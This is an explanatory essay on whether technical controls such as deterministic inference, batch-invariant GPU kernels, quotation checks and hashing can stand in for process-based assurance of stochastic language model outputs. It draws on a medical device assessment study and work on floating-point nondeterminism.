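# Whether technical controls can replace process-based assurance for stochastic AI outputs

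## What is a stochastic AI output, and what would assure it?

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, and in ordinary use it picks each piece partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Such outputs are called stochastic. Industries that run dangerous machinery have long asked for the opposite. The US aviation regulator, for instance, requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, so that the same inputs always give the same result.

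People who rely on a stochastic output need a reason to trust an answer that nobody has seen before. That reason can come partly from mechanisms around the model that restrict, check or monitor its output, and partly from the organisation that specifies, tests and supervises the system, controls changes to it and keeps the records. The mechanisms are usually cheaper and faster, so it matters how much of the organisation's work they can take over.

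In medical device regulation, for example, a manufacturer has to show that its documents meet each applicable requirement, and experts judge each one separately. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, had models draft these judgments. For one requirement and one set of documents, the model returns a label (Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine), a short reason and the passages it relies on, quoted word for word. In the intended use, a qualified expert checks the draft against the source, and only the expert's decision enters the quality record.

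Suzuki sent identical requests repeatedly to 14 commercial deployments, each a model accessed through a particular service. In 12 of them, the label changed on at least one request. For example, one requirement for blood glucose meters was that a study use at least two meters and take at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. Of five same-day runs of Claude Opus 5.5, one returned Satisfied and cited a precision study with ten meters. Another returned Not satisfied and cited an interference study in the same document that had tested each meter with two replicates. The other three returned Cannot determine.

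### How a language model writes

A model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

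$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the next token.

Suppose the model is about to write its label and only three tokens are possible: "Satisfied", "Not" (the start of "Not satisfied") and "Cannot" (the start of "Cannot determine"). Let their scores be 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probabilities. At *T* = 0.5 the scores double to 4, 2 and 0 before exponentiation, which widens the gaps between them.

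| Next token | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Not | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Cannot | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

To draw a token, the computer lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, generates a number in that range and takes the token whose stretch contains it. The number 0.72 gives "Not" at *T* = 1 and "Satisfied" at *T* = 0.5. Two independent runs would disagree about 49% of the time at *T* = 1 and about 23% at *T* = 0.5. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the scores. If the right label is "Cannot determine", it makes the runs agree more often but makes the right answer rarer. There is also no principled value to aim for. According to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), people typically choose a temperature by trying values on their own application.

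At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw. Outputs from commercial services can still vary at temperature 0 because the services process requests in batches, and changes in batch size slightly alter the arithmetic, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Many services no longer offer the setting. Of Suzuki's 14 deployments, eight rejected temperature 0 and four accepted it but ignored it, according to the provider's documentation.

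Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens before the draw. It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities total at least *p*, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. With *p* = 0.9 and *T* = 1, "Satisfied" and "Not" together reach 0.910, so they stay, with new probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and "Cannot" is removed. This protects against nonsense when the unlikely tokens are nonsense, but here it removes the model's only option for reporting that the documents do not settle the matter.

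A seed is the starting value that determines the entire sequence of random numbers an algorithm produces, so two runs with the same seed, scores and sampling code draw the same tokens at any temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) demonstrates this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on an ordinary processor. A seed doesn't guarantee the same output if the scores change between runs. It also doesn't improve the output's quality. In the example above, a seed that produces 0.72 yields "Not" every time, although the model scores "Satisfied" higher.

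Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so one different draw can change everything after it. This matters most in an agent, a system in which the model's text triggers actions. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example, a command to look up an order differs by a few tokens from a command to escalate the dispute. They also calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> different 20-token continuations. Nobody can list and approve every possible output in advance.

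### Determinism, consistency, correctness, reliability and safety

Much of the argument about trusting stochastic systems goes wrong because people treat these five properties as one, when a system can have any of them without the next.

Determinism means that identical inputs and configuration always give an identical output. Whether a system is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as an input, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. An operator who counts every customer's traffic as input can truthfully call a server deterministic even though each customer gets varying answers to the same request.

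Consistency is how far repeated runs agree in the respect that matters, such as the label. Suzuki built a system that returned byte-identical results on one model of graphics processor. On a different processor model, its results were again perfectly repeatable, including on a second machine, but 34 of the 776 labels differed from the original ones. The labels therefore depended on which processor the manufacturer had bought, even though each set-up was deterministic. A system can also give consistent labels without being deterministic. Through one of its two services, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on one day for each of 70 requests, although the text of its answer varied for 14 of them.

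Correctness is agreement with the truth, or with the best available reference. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of gene statistics and asked each for the top 20 genes in a borderline range. Each model returned the same list in all ten runs. Gemini's list fully matched the reference list from a standard statistical program, GPT-5.2's had an overlap of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude's had none. In a separate check, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, and these recurred from run to run. This was one dataset and the models are no longer current, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's models can do. But two of the models repeated a wrong list ten times, which is enough to show that agreement between runs is not evidence of correctness.

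Unlike the correctness of a single output, reliability is a property of a system over many uses. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure". An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts at a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it has only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They measure consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, but five failures score a perfect 1, so the measure should never be read alone.

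Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it depends on more than the system itself. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer writing in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable when fired in an empty desert or a crowded mall, but far less safe in the mall. She argues that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that testing can only show whether software is consistent with its requirements. A drafting system could judge every glucose meter correctly against the rule on the number of measurements, and patients could still be harmed by a fault that no rule mentions.

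### Technical controls and process-based assurance

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *technical controls* as safeguards that an information system carries out through its hardware, software or firmware. That definition comes from security. For AI outputs, a technical control is a mechanism in the system that restricts, checks or monitors outputs without a person deciding each case.

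NIST defines assurance, in wording adopted from an international standard, as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance therefore always concerns a particular claim. The standard's current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), builds on the same idea, with claims supported by argument and evidence. Process-based assurance is justified confidence that comes from how people specify, test, change, supervise and document a system, and from who those people are.

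Aviation has a well-developed form of process-based assurance. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises guidance that sets objectives for each stage of a program's life, activities for meeting them, and evidence that they have been met. The software's level depends on how severe a failure could be, and determines which objectives apply. Anyone who modifies approved software analyses what the change affects and what they must verify again. The evidence is all about how people made and changed the program.

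Both kinds of measure can surround the model that drafts device judgments:

| Point in the work | Technical control | Process step |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | A schema that permits only the three labels and the required fields | Experts decide which rules apply and write each requirement as an item to assess |
| Before first use | Fixed sampling settings; serving that keeps other users' requests from affecting the result | The organisation validates the system for its intended use |
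| After each draft | A program that finds every quotation in its source; a second model that grades the reason | A qualified expert reads the draft against the source, decides, and answers for the decision |
| Over months of use | A monitor that raises an alarm when the mix of labels shifts | Staff assess and record every change, and investigate errors |
| At audit | Hashes, short codes computed from a file that reveal any later alteration | The organisation retains its records, and an outsider examines them |

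Suzuki's study used the schema, controlled serving, quotation check and hashes. The second model and the monitor are further options. The process column is only a sketch, because the processes an organisation adds depend heavily on how it divides responsibility and who has authority to stop the system.

### What it would mean to replace a process step

A control replaces a process step only if people can drop the step, keep the control, and lose no justified confidence in the claim the step supported. People often say "replace" when a control only reduces or supports a step. A control reduces a step when people still carry it out, but on fewer cases or in less depth. It supports a step when people still carry it out in full, but with better evidence.

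The quotation check is a fair candidate for replacement, because a program can search the cited document to confirm that each quoted passage appears there. In Suzuki's main run, this check changed 32 of the 776 labels to Cannot determine. With the program in place, experts don't need to search for the quotations by hand. But the search can't establish whether a passage supports the label. In the glucose meter example, the two opposite labels rested on different studies in the same document, and finding the quoted words gives no reason to prefer either label.

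Hashes and repeatable output reduce the work of change control. When Suzuki switched processors, comparing the hashes at each stage showed which assessments had changed and where the difference had entered, so a validation team would know where to start. He cautions that an assessment may have been affected even if it didn't change, so comparing hashes can't replace change control. The same stored data let an auditor see the prompt and passages exactly as the expert saw them, but the auditor still has to judge whether the expert was right.

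The test requires confidence to be justified. Suzuki notes that even expert users have a documented tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. A reviewer who has begun approving drafts without reading them may feel as confident as before, with much less reason to. The test also favours controls in one respect, because they should be compared with the step as people actually perform it. If tired reviewers miss many errors, a fairly modest checker could catch as many as they do.

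A technical control could not do everything that process steps do, because one step often supports several claims. Expert review catches mistakes and also ensures that an identifiable person has taken the decision. A control that catches the same mistakes may do nothing to ensure that a person has decided. Removing the review also changes the consequences of an error. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. They want reliability measurements to complement human oversight, sandboxed testing and monitoring.

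Aviation has for decades allowed software tools to eliminate, reduce or automate process steps. If nobody verifies a tool's output, the tool needs its own qualification. The FAA circular describes five levels of qualification, with separate objectives and evidence. Part of the assurance work therefore moves to the tool. A program that matches quotations is small enough for people to test thoroughly, but a second language model that grades the first one's reasons also produces stochastic outputs, and someone has to supply grounds for trusting those.

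## Can a model be made to give the same output every time?

People who run a model themselves can get byte-identical answers today if they use an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), one fixed type of graphics processor and suitable serving software. Customers of commercial services generally can't. In October 2026, Suzuki sent 70 requests repeatedly to 14 commercial deployments, and none returned identical text each time for all 70 requests.

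### Why temperature 0 is not enough

At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so any variation has to come from the scores. The scores vary because the processor rounds the result of each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Floating-point numbers, the usual format for such calculations, keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but the order still matters. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

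A model's scores come from very long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among many cores. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. This contradicts the common assumption that results vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. The GPU adds the numbers in the same order each time it repeats the same work, but the order changes when the amount of work changes, and that can alter the result.

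*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a GPU with two cores. If the row arrives alone, the GPU splits it to keep both cores busy and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If four rows arrive together, each core can take whole rows, and the same row is added as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. The last digits of the two totals may differ. A server processes waiting requests together in batches, so the number of rows depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Customers can't see or control this number.

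Usually the difference is harmless, because the top token leads by a wide margin. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured that margin at 2.6 million positions in the output of three small models. At about 1% of positions, the two highest scores were within 0.1 of each other, so the top token was at most about 1.1 times as probable as the runner-up. Running the same model on another type of GPU, in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, shifted the gap by a median of 0.063, which is enough to reverse many of these close calls. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such reversal. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

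One reversal is rare, but an answer offers many chances for one. If each token has an independent probability *p* of flipping, two runs of *L* tokens diverge somewhere with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^L$$

With *p* at one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of diverging. When Cooper and colleagues applied this formula to their measured margins, it typically predicted about 1.5 times the divergence they observed, which is close for such a simple model. Once two runs differ by a token, each continues from its own text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared requests served alone with the same requests served under load. The outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

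In September 2025, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The company then replaced the programs that do the model's arithmetic with versions that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

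### More digits help, but only so far

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so small differences can grow larger. Yuan and colleagues ran two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which covered every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The ordinary models' accuracy varied by less than 2 points.

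The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three answers, and the models are small and old by now. The lengths are better evidence that the runs took quite different paths. A difference of a few points between two models on a benchmark may come from the hardware.

Yuan and colleagues propose using more precise arithmetic. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere in the common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit. But 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time, so they built LayerCast, which stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with it.

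Higher precision alone can't bring that figure to zero. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of tokens close enough to a tie to flip is roughly proportional to the size of the rounding noise, so ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many flips. Guaranteeing identical output requires doing the same additions in the same order every time.

### Fixing the order

Kernels are the small programs that perform a GPU's individual operations. A batch-invariant kernel splits each sum the same way for every batch size. This makes it slower, because the best split for one row is a poor one for 200. Thinking Machines ran a separate speed test of its first, largely unoptimised version, using the smaller Qwen3-8B to write 1,000 short texts. This took 26 seconds by default and 55 in deterministic mode, which fell to 42 after the company improved one of the kernels. Two widely used open-source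 serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added batch-invariant modes.

A deterministic mode slows down every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues served 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Switching SGLang to its deterministic mode for that request cut the server's total output from 931 to 415 tokens a second.

Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens first and checks them afterwards. It processes the prompt without mixing in other requests, which settles the first token of the answer. Suppose it then generates three more tokens in ordinary, changing batches. It holds these back from the user and runs all four tokens through the same model again, in a pass whose size never changes, so that the sums always follow the same order. The pass shows which token the model would have generated at each place. If all three match, the server releases them with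 one further token from the pass. If only the first of the three matches, the server releases it and the pass's version of the second, discards the rest and continues from there. It also overwrites the intermediate results stored from the ordinary batches, because tiny differences in those could alter later tokens.

LLM-42 checks 32 to 64 tokens at a time, and only for requests flagged as needing deterministic output. In the example with 11 requests, it delivered 911 tokens a second. Gond and colleagues tested it on one model with 8 billion parameters, where it had to rewrite at most 11% of tokens. Zhao and colleagues got less favourable results with other models. LLM-42 threw away 18% of tokens for Qwen3-8B and 45% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many component networks. They suggest that a tiny numerical difference can change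 which components the model uses, so that the two runs then do different calculations. This result matters because many of the largest models have this design, but it comes from the developers of a rival system.

That rival, CoRun, keeps the ordinary fast kernels and makes the batch size constant. It processes each prompt by itself, then generates answers in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. This works because most fast kernels give a request the same result in any place in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. The method suits large jobs that keep the places full. With a single active request and more than 64 places, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels. Zhao and colleagues support their claim of determinism with a proof and a small test of 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer. The Feynman answers were still identical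 at that length, but Zhao and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the chosen tokens exactly, which can reveal differences too small to change the text.

The published speeds depend heavily on the comparison:

| Method | Models tested | Measured speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Llama 3.1 8B | 24–36% less output than SGLang's default | Gond and colleagues |
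| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3 | Up to 74% less output than vLLM's default | Zhao and colleagues |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Gemma 4 31B | 18% more time than with the mode off | Suzuki |
| LLM-42, with every request deterministic | Llama 3.1 8B | Faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, 6% slower on the other | Gond and colleagues |
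| CoRun | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3 | 15–324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Zhao and colleagues |

The same vLLM feature reduced performance by 18% in one study and by up to 74% in another, which used different models, hardware and loads. Anyone planning for deterministic output would have to measure the loss on their own workload.

### Where deterministic modes still fail

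A busy server changes more than batch size. It may process a long prompt in one go or in chunks, and it may reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vosti* that a deterministic system must give the same result despite these changes. By their definition, two requests with the same prompt, starting sampler state and configuration must produce identical scores and tokens at every position that both reach.

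Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this standard, comparing the complete list of scores for the next token bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, another small open-weight model, all four configurations of the two programs showed mismatches in every category of test. When they varied how vLLM divided the prompt into chunks, none of the 90 comparisons matched. A mismatch in the scores does not necessarily change the words in the output, and Qin and colleagues do not call every mismatch a bug.

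Suzuki found that lowering the number of prompt tokens a server processes in one step can change a model's wording, and sometimes its decisions, even in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. He had a newer Gemma model judge 776 pairs of a device and a requirement, and lowered the limit from 16,600 tokens to 4,096. With one request at a time, nothing changed. With eight at once, the text differed from the original for 114 pairs in one run and 122 in another, and the label differed for 6 and 8 pairs, respectively. When several prompts shared the smaller limit, the server divided them differently depending on which other requests were present, and the kernels did not compensate for that.

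Qin and colleagues' alternative, Vosti, selects its kernels at startup and doesn't change them in response to load. Computer-checked proofs cover the scheduling and storage of requests and the order of the arithmetic. The proofs still rely on some unproved parts, including the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU instructions. In tests on seven Llama and Gemma models, all 5,488 comparisons matched. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes.

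None of these systems is guaranteed to give the same answer on a different type of GPU. Modern GPUs get much of their speed from special units for multiplying matrices, and the rounding inside these units is undocumented and differs between generations. Cooper and colleagues ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three types of NVIDIA GPU at temperature 0. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems.

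The ReproFuse system uses ordinary instructions instead of the special units. An international standard specifies the exact result of each instruction, and ReproFuse always adds numbers in the same order. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, every response matched across the three GPUs. In the twelfth, the responses to one problem diverged because of a single tied token, but the final answer was the same. ReproFuse makes only the largest part of the calculation reproducible, and nobody has yet shown the same result for a large model.

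The standard prompt template for one of the models in the experiment inserts the current date, so runs that crossed midnight received slightly different prompts. This difference alone could make it look as if the hardware had changed the answer on up to 38% of problems.

### What customers of commercial services get

Suzuki's first experiment measured what an ordinary customer sees. He used seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services, for a total of 14 deployments. Each of the 70 requests contained public documents about a blood glucose meter, between 12,000 and 500,000 characters long, and one requirement for the model to judge. He sent each request five times on each of two consecutive days, without changing a byte. He set the temperature and seed to 0 wherever the service accepted them, and left the amount of reasoning at its default.

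The table gives the first day's results. Each pair of numbers lists the developer's own service first, then the second service. For Google's models, these are the Gemini API and Google's Agent Platform.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Seed | Requests (of 70) with a changed label | With changed cited passages | With any changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, Azure) | Rejected | Accepted | 6, 10 | 11, 15 | 70, 70 |
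| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI, Azure) | Rejected | Accepted | 14, 18 | 20, 25 | 70, 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, Amazon) | Rejected | Not accepted | 11, 10 | 23, 28 | 70, 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic, Amazon) | Rejected | Not accepted | 13, 14 | 42, 42 | 70, 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic, Amazon) | Accepted | Not accepted | 4, 0 | 11, 1 | 31, 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Ignored | Accepted | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 14, 11 |
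| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | Ignored | Accepted | 0, 1 | 3, 3 | 52, 61 |

Ten deployments changed at least one label within a day. The two deployments of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave steady labels on each day, but overnight one changed one label and the other changed two, under the same model name. In total, 12 deployments changed at least one label. A customer who tested Gemini 3.8 Flash for only one day would have missed the overnight changes.

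In 12 of the 14 deployments, the passages cited as evidence for the label changed on more requests than the label did. Claude Haiku 5.5, used through Anthropic's service, gave the same label across runs on 57 of the 70 requests, but on 30 of those 57 it cited different passages. An expert who checks such a draft may therefore see different evidence for the same conclusion, depending on the run.

Customers have little control over any of this with the newest models. Temperature 0 worked only for Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest of the three Claude models in the test. According to Google's documentation, which Suzuki consulted in October 2026, the Gemini API has ignored temperature and top-p since Gemini 3.6 Flash. The OpenAI and Google deployments accepted a seed, but their text still varied. Providers describe seeds as "best effort" and temperature 0 as not "fully deterministic".

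The eight deployments that rejected temperature 0 presumably kept drawing tokens at random, so it is unsurprising that their outputs varied. The study doesn't show how much of that variation came from those draws and how much from the arithmetic. Claude Haiku 4.5 is more informative because it ran at temperature 0, without reasoning, through both services. The same version with the same settings changed its text on 31 requests through Anthropic's service and on 2 through Amazon's, so a model's name is not enough to predict how repeatable its answers will be. The small numbers in the table also call for some caution, because five identical answers to one request rule out, at the usual 95% level, only a chance of more than 45% that any given run would differ.

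Suzuki tried two simple remedies. One was to turn reasoning down to the minimum on the eight deployments that allowed it, which left almost none. The number of requests with a changed label rose in seven of the eight, although Yuan and colleagues' findings might suggest that less reasoning would give steadier answers. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI, the number rose from 14 to 42. Perhaps a model that reasons less favors its chosen label less strongly, though the experiment did not test that.

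Shorter prompts made a few deployments more consistent. Suzuki sent 49 requests that contained only the six most relevant passages, about 8,000 characters in all. Nine deployments still changed their text on nearly every request, but both Gemini models, when called through the Gemini API, returned identical text in all ten runs of all 49 requests. This was the closest any commercial service came to determinism, and Google does not promise that it will last.

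### A complete pipeline on one type of processor

Suzuki also sent the 70 long requests to his own server, which ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. He collected 700 answers over two days, and all the answers to each request were byte-identical. Because a quiet server might give identical answers even without this mode, he then sent requests from eight senders at once. With the mode on, all 350 answers matched the earlier ones. With it off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the label on 5. Because no other setting changed, this is the clearest evidence in the study that ordinary batching can change a decision. The run took 65.9 minutes with the mode on and 55.9 with it off, which is the 18% increase shown in the earlier table.

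A working system contains more than a language model. Suzuki's second experiment covered a full pipeline. A program extracts text from each document, and a second model reads any scanned pages. The program cuts the text into chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each requirement, it retrieves the six best-matching chunks, and Gemma judges them. A final program checks the quotations and stores the result. Every stage records a hash of its output.

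He ran 337 documents on 83 glucose meters through this pipeline, which produced the 776 judgments. He then repeated the work under conditions that should not change the results. He interrupted and restarted it, reversed the order of the documents, processed up to 16 items at once, added and then deleted a document, moved to a second machine with the same type of GPU, and ran it on another day. Every hash at every stage matched. Four runs on infusion pump documents, with 516 judgments each, also agreed throughout.

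The stages that supply text to the language model also had to be made deterministic. Without batch invariance in the scanning stage, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 scanned documents. Without it in the embedding stage, the embeddings changed for nearly all 337 documents. Some common search indexes returned different passages when rebuilt from the same data. An organisation that made only its language model deterministic could therefore still get varying answers, because the passages given to the model would vary.

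The guarantee no longer held when he switched from the original RTX PRO 6000 GPU to an NVIDIA H100. The scanned text differed for 10 documents, every set of embeddings changed, and the model received a different prompt for 126 of the 776 judgments. In total, 34 labels changed. For 30 of them, the prompt was exactly the same on both GPUs, so the difference arose in the language model's arithmetic.

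Suzuki works for the company that sells this pipeline, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the result yet. He has promised to publish the prompts, outputs and hashes so that others can check his analysis. He has also promised a reference version they could run themselves.

### Who can have determinism today

An organisation can get the same output every time if it serves an open-weight model itself, but this does not work with every such model. Suzuki could not run Qwen3.8-27B in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which vLLM still labels a beta feature. Gemma 3 failed Qin and colleagues' tests in programs where Llama 3.1 passed. It makes sense to test the exact combination of model, software and hardware under a realistic load, with prompts as long as the real ones.

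Running costs can be modest. Suzuki's 776 judgments took about 20 minutes on one GPU and cost roughly $0.76 at a discounted rental price. One day's 350 long requests cost about $3.80 on his own server, compared with $1.08 for GPT-6 Luna, $72 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $100 for GPT-6 Astra at list prices. These figures exclude the labour of building and maintaining the system, and Suzuki did not measure which model judged best. An organisation that needs the strongest commercial models can't currently buy them with a guarantee of identical output.

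That could change. Model size is not the obstacle, since CoRun ran on two of the larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. LLM-42 shows how a provider could offer determinism for selected requests without slowing the rest. Until providers do so, customers can test the exact service they intend to use over several days to measure how often its answers change, and they can keep a copy of every answer they rely on.

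Operators who run their own model have to keep the whole configuration fixed, including the type of GPU and the server's scheduling settings, so the guarantee of identical output lasts only as long as they can obtain and run the same hardware.

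## Does giving the same output every time make a system safer?

Determinism mostly helps the people who test and repair a system. Suppose a drafting system wrongly approves a glucose meter. If the system is deterministic, engineers can reproduce the error and change one thing at a time until it disappears. If its outputs vary, the error may not recur even without a repair, so its absence after a repair doesn't show that the repair worked.

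A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases after a change to check that nothing has become worse. The result is hard to interpret when outputs vary between runs. If a tester had edited Suzuki's prompt for Claude Opus 5.5 and then seen eight labels change, they would have learned very little, because 11 changed on Anthropic's service without any edit. On a deterministic system, the edit would have caused all eight changes.

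Results vary more on individual cases than in total, because random differences partly cancel in a total. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, ran each task three times. An agent's total score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, but its result on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. A regression test compares single cases, so it doesn't benefit from this cancellation. Total scores can also mislead. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each of its coding agents ten times and found that scores varied even at temperature 0, so a three-point gain in one run may be chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts the spread at 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 attempts.

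A team can also deal with noise by running every test many times and comparing success rates, so determinism reduces the number of runs needed but isn't essential for testing. Even *Stochastic CHAOS*, which argues against determinism as a general goal, calls it extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits. But determinism doesn't show whether a change was an improvement. For each label that changed when Suzuki switched processors, someone would still have to work out which version was right.

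### Two systems that are wrong 1% of the time

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, each of which arrives ten times a year. One version has a 1% chance of giving a wrong output on every request. Another is deterministic and always gets the same ten cases wrong.

| | Errs at random on 1% of requests | Always errs on the same 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs per year | About 100 | 100 |
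| Cases with at least one wrong output | About 96 | 10 |
| Testing every case once | Finds about 10 errors; a second round finds mostly different ones | Finds all 10 bad cases |
| Sending a wrong request again | Gives the right output 99% of the time | Gives the same wrong output |

If the organisation can test all 1,000 cases, the deterministic version is better, because staff can send the ten bad cases to an expert and no errors remain until something changes. Rabanser and colleagues make this argument for measuring consistency: when an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, developers can debug those tasks and put guardrails around them.

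The advantage depends on finding the bad cases. Out of a million cases, the deterministic version gets 10,000 wrong, and testing 1,000 cases would find about ten of those. Running each request twice wouldn't reveal any of the others. If the errors were random instead, a second run would contradict 99% of the wrong outputs. Real models fall between the two versions, since they get some cases right every time, some wrong every time, and are sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the rest.

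Someone who gets a random wrong answer will probably get the right one by asking again, but a deterministic error reaches everyone who submits the same case, and asking again seems to confirm it. The essay *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* argues that users notice mistakes that vary, whereas a repeated mistake can "blend into the background of expected behavior". It offers no data on users, but the concern is reasonable. The essay adds that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules, is more useful to an attacker if it works every time.

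Determinism can make a system fairer. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests, so customers in the same position get different treatment. A deterministic agent would treat them alike, as long as their requests were worded identically.

### Why people trust compilers

*Nondeterminism's not the problem* uses a thought experiment to challenge a common explanation for why programmers seldom review the output of a compiler, the program that translates their code into machine instructions. The explanation is that compilers are deterministic. If a compiler chose at random which of the processor's storage slots held each value, it would produce a different file every time, but the program would still do what its author wrote. Someone would still need to review a language model's code even if the model were deterministic.

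The essay attributes the difference to specification. Java has an 892-page document that states what each program must do, so any departure from it is a bug that someone can fix, while a prompt has no such defined meaning. The example shows that repeatable output is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to deserve trust. But the essay goes too far in calling determinism "completely irrelevant", because if one of the random compiler's choices triggered a bug, its developers would have great trouble reproducing it.

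### A reworded request is a new request

Determinism guarantees the same output only for an identical prompt, so adding even a comma can change the output. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) uses "replicability" for agreement between runs of one model on the same prompt, and "robustness" for results that hold across different prompts and models. It describes robustness as the larger problem.

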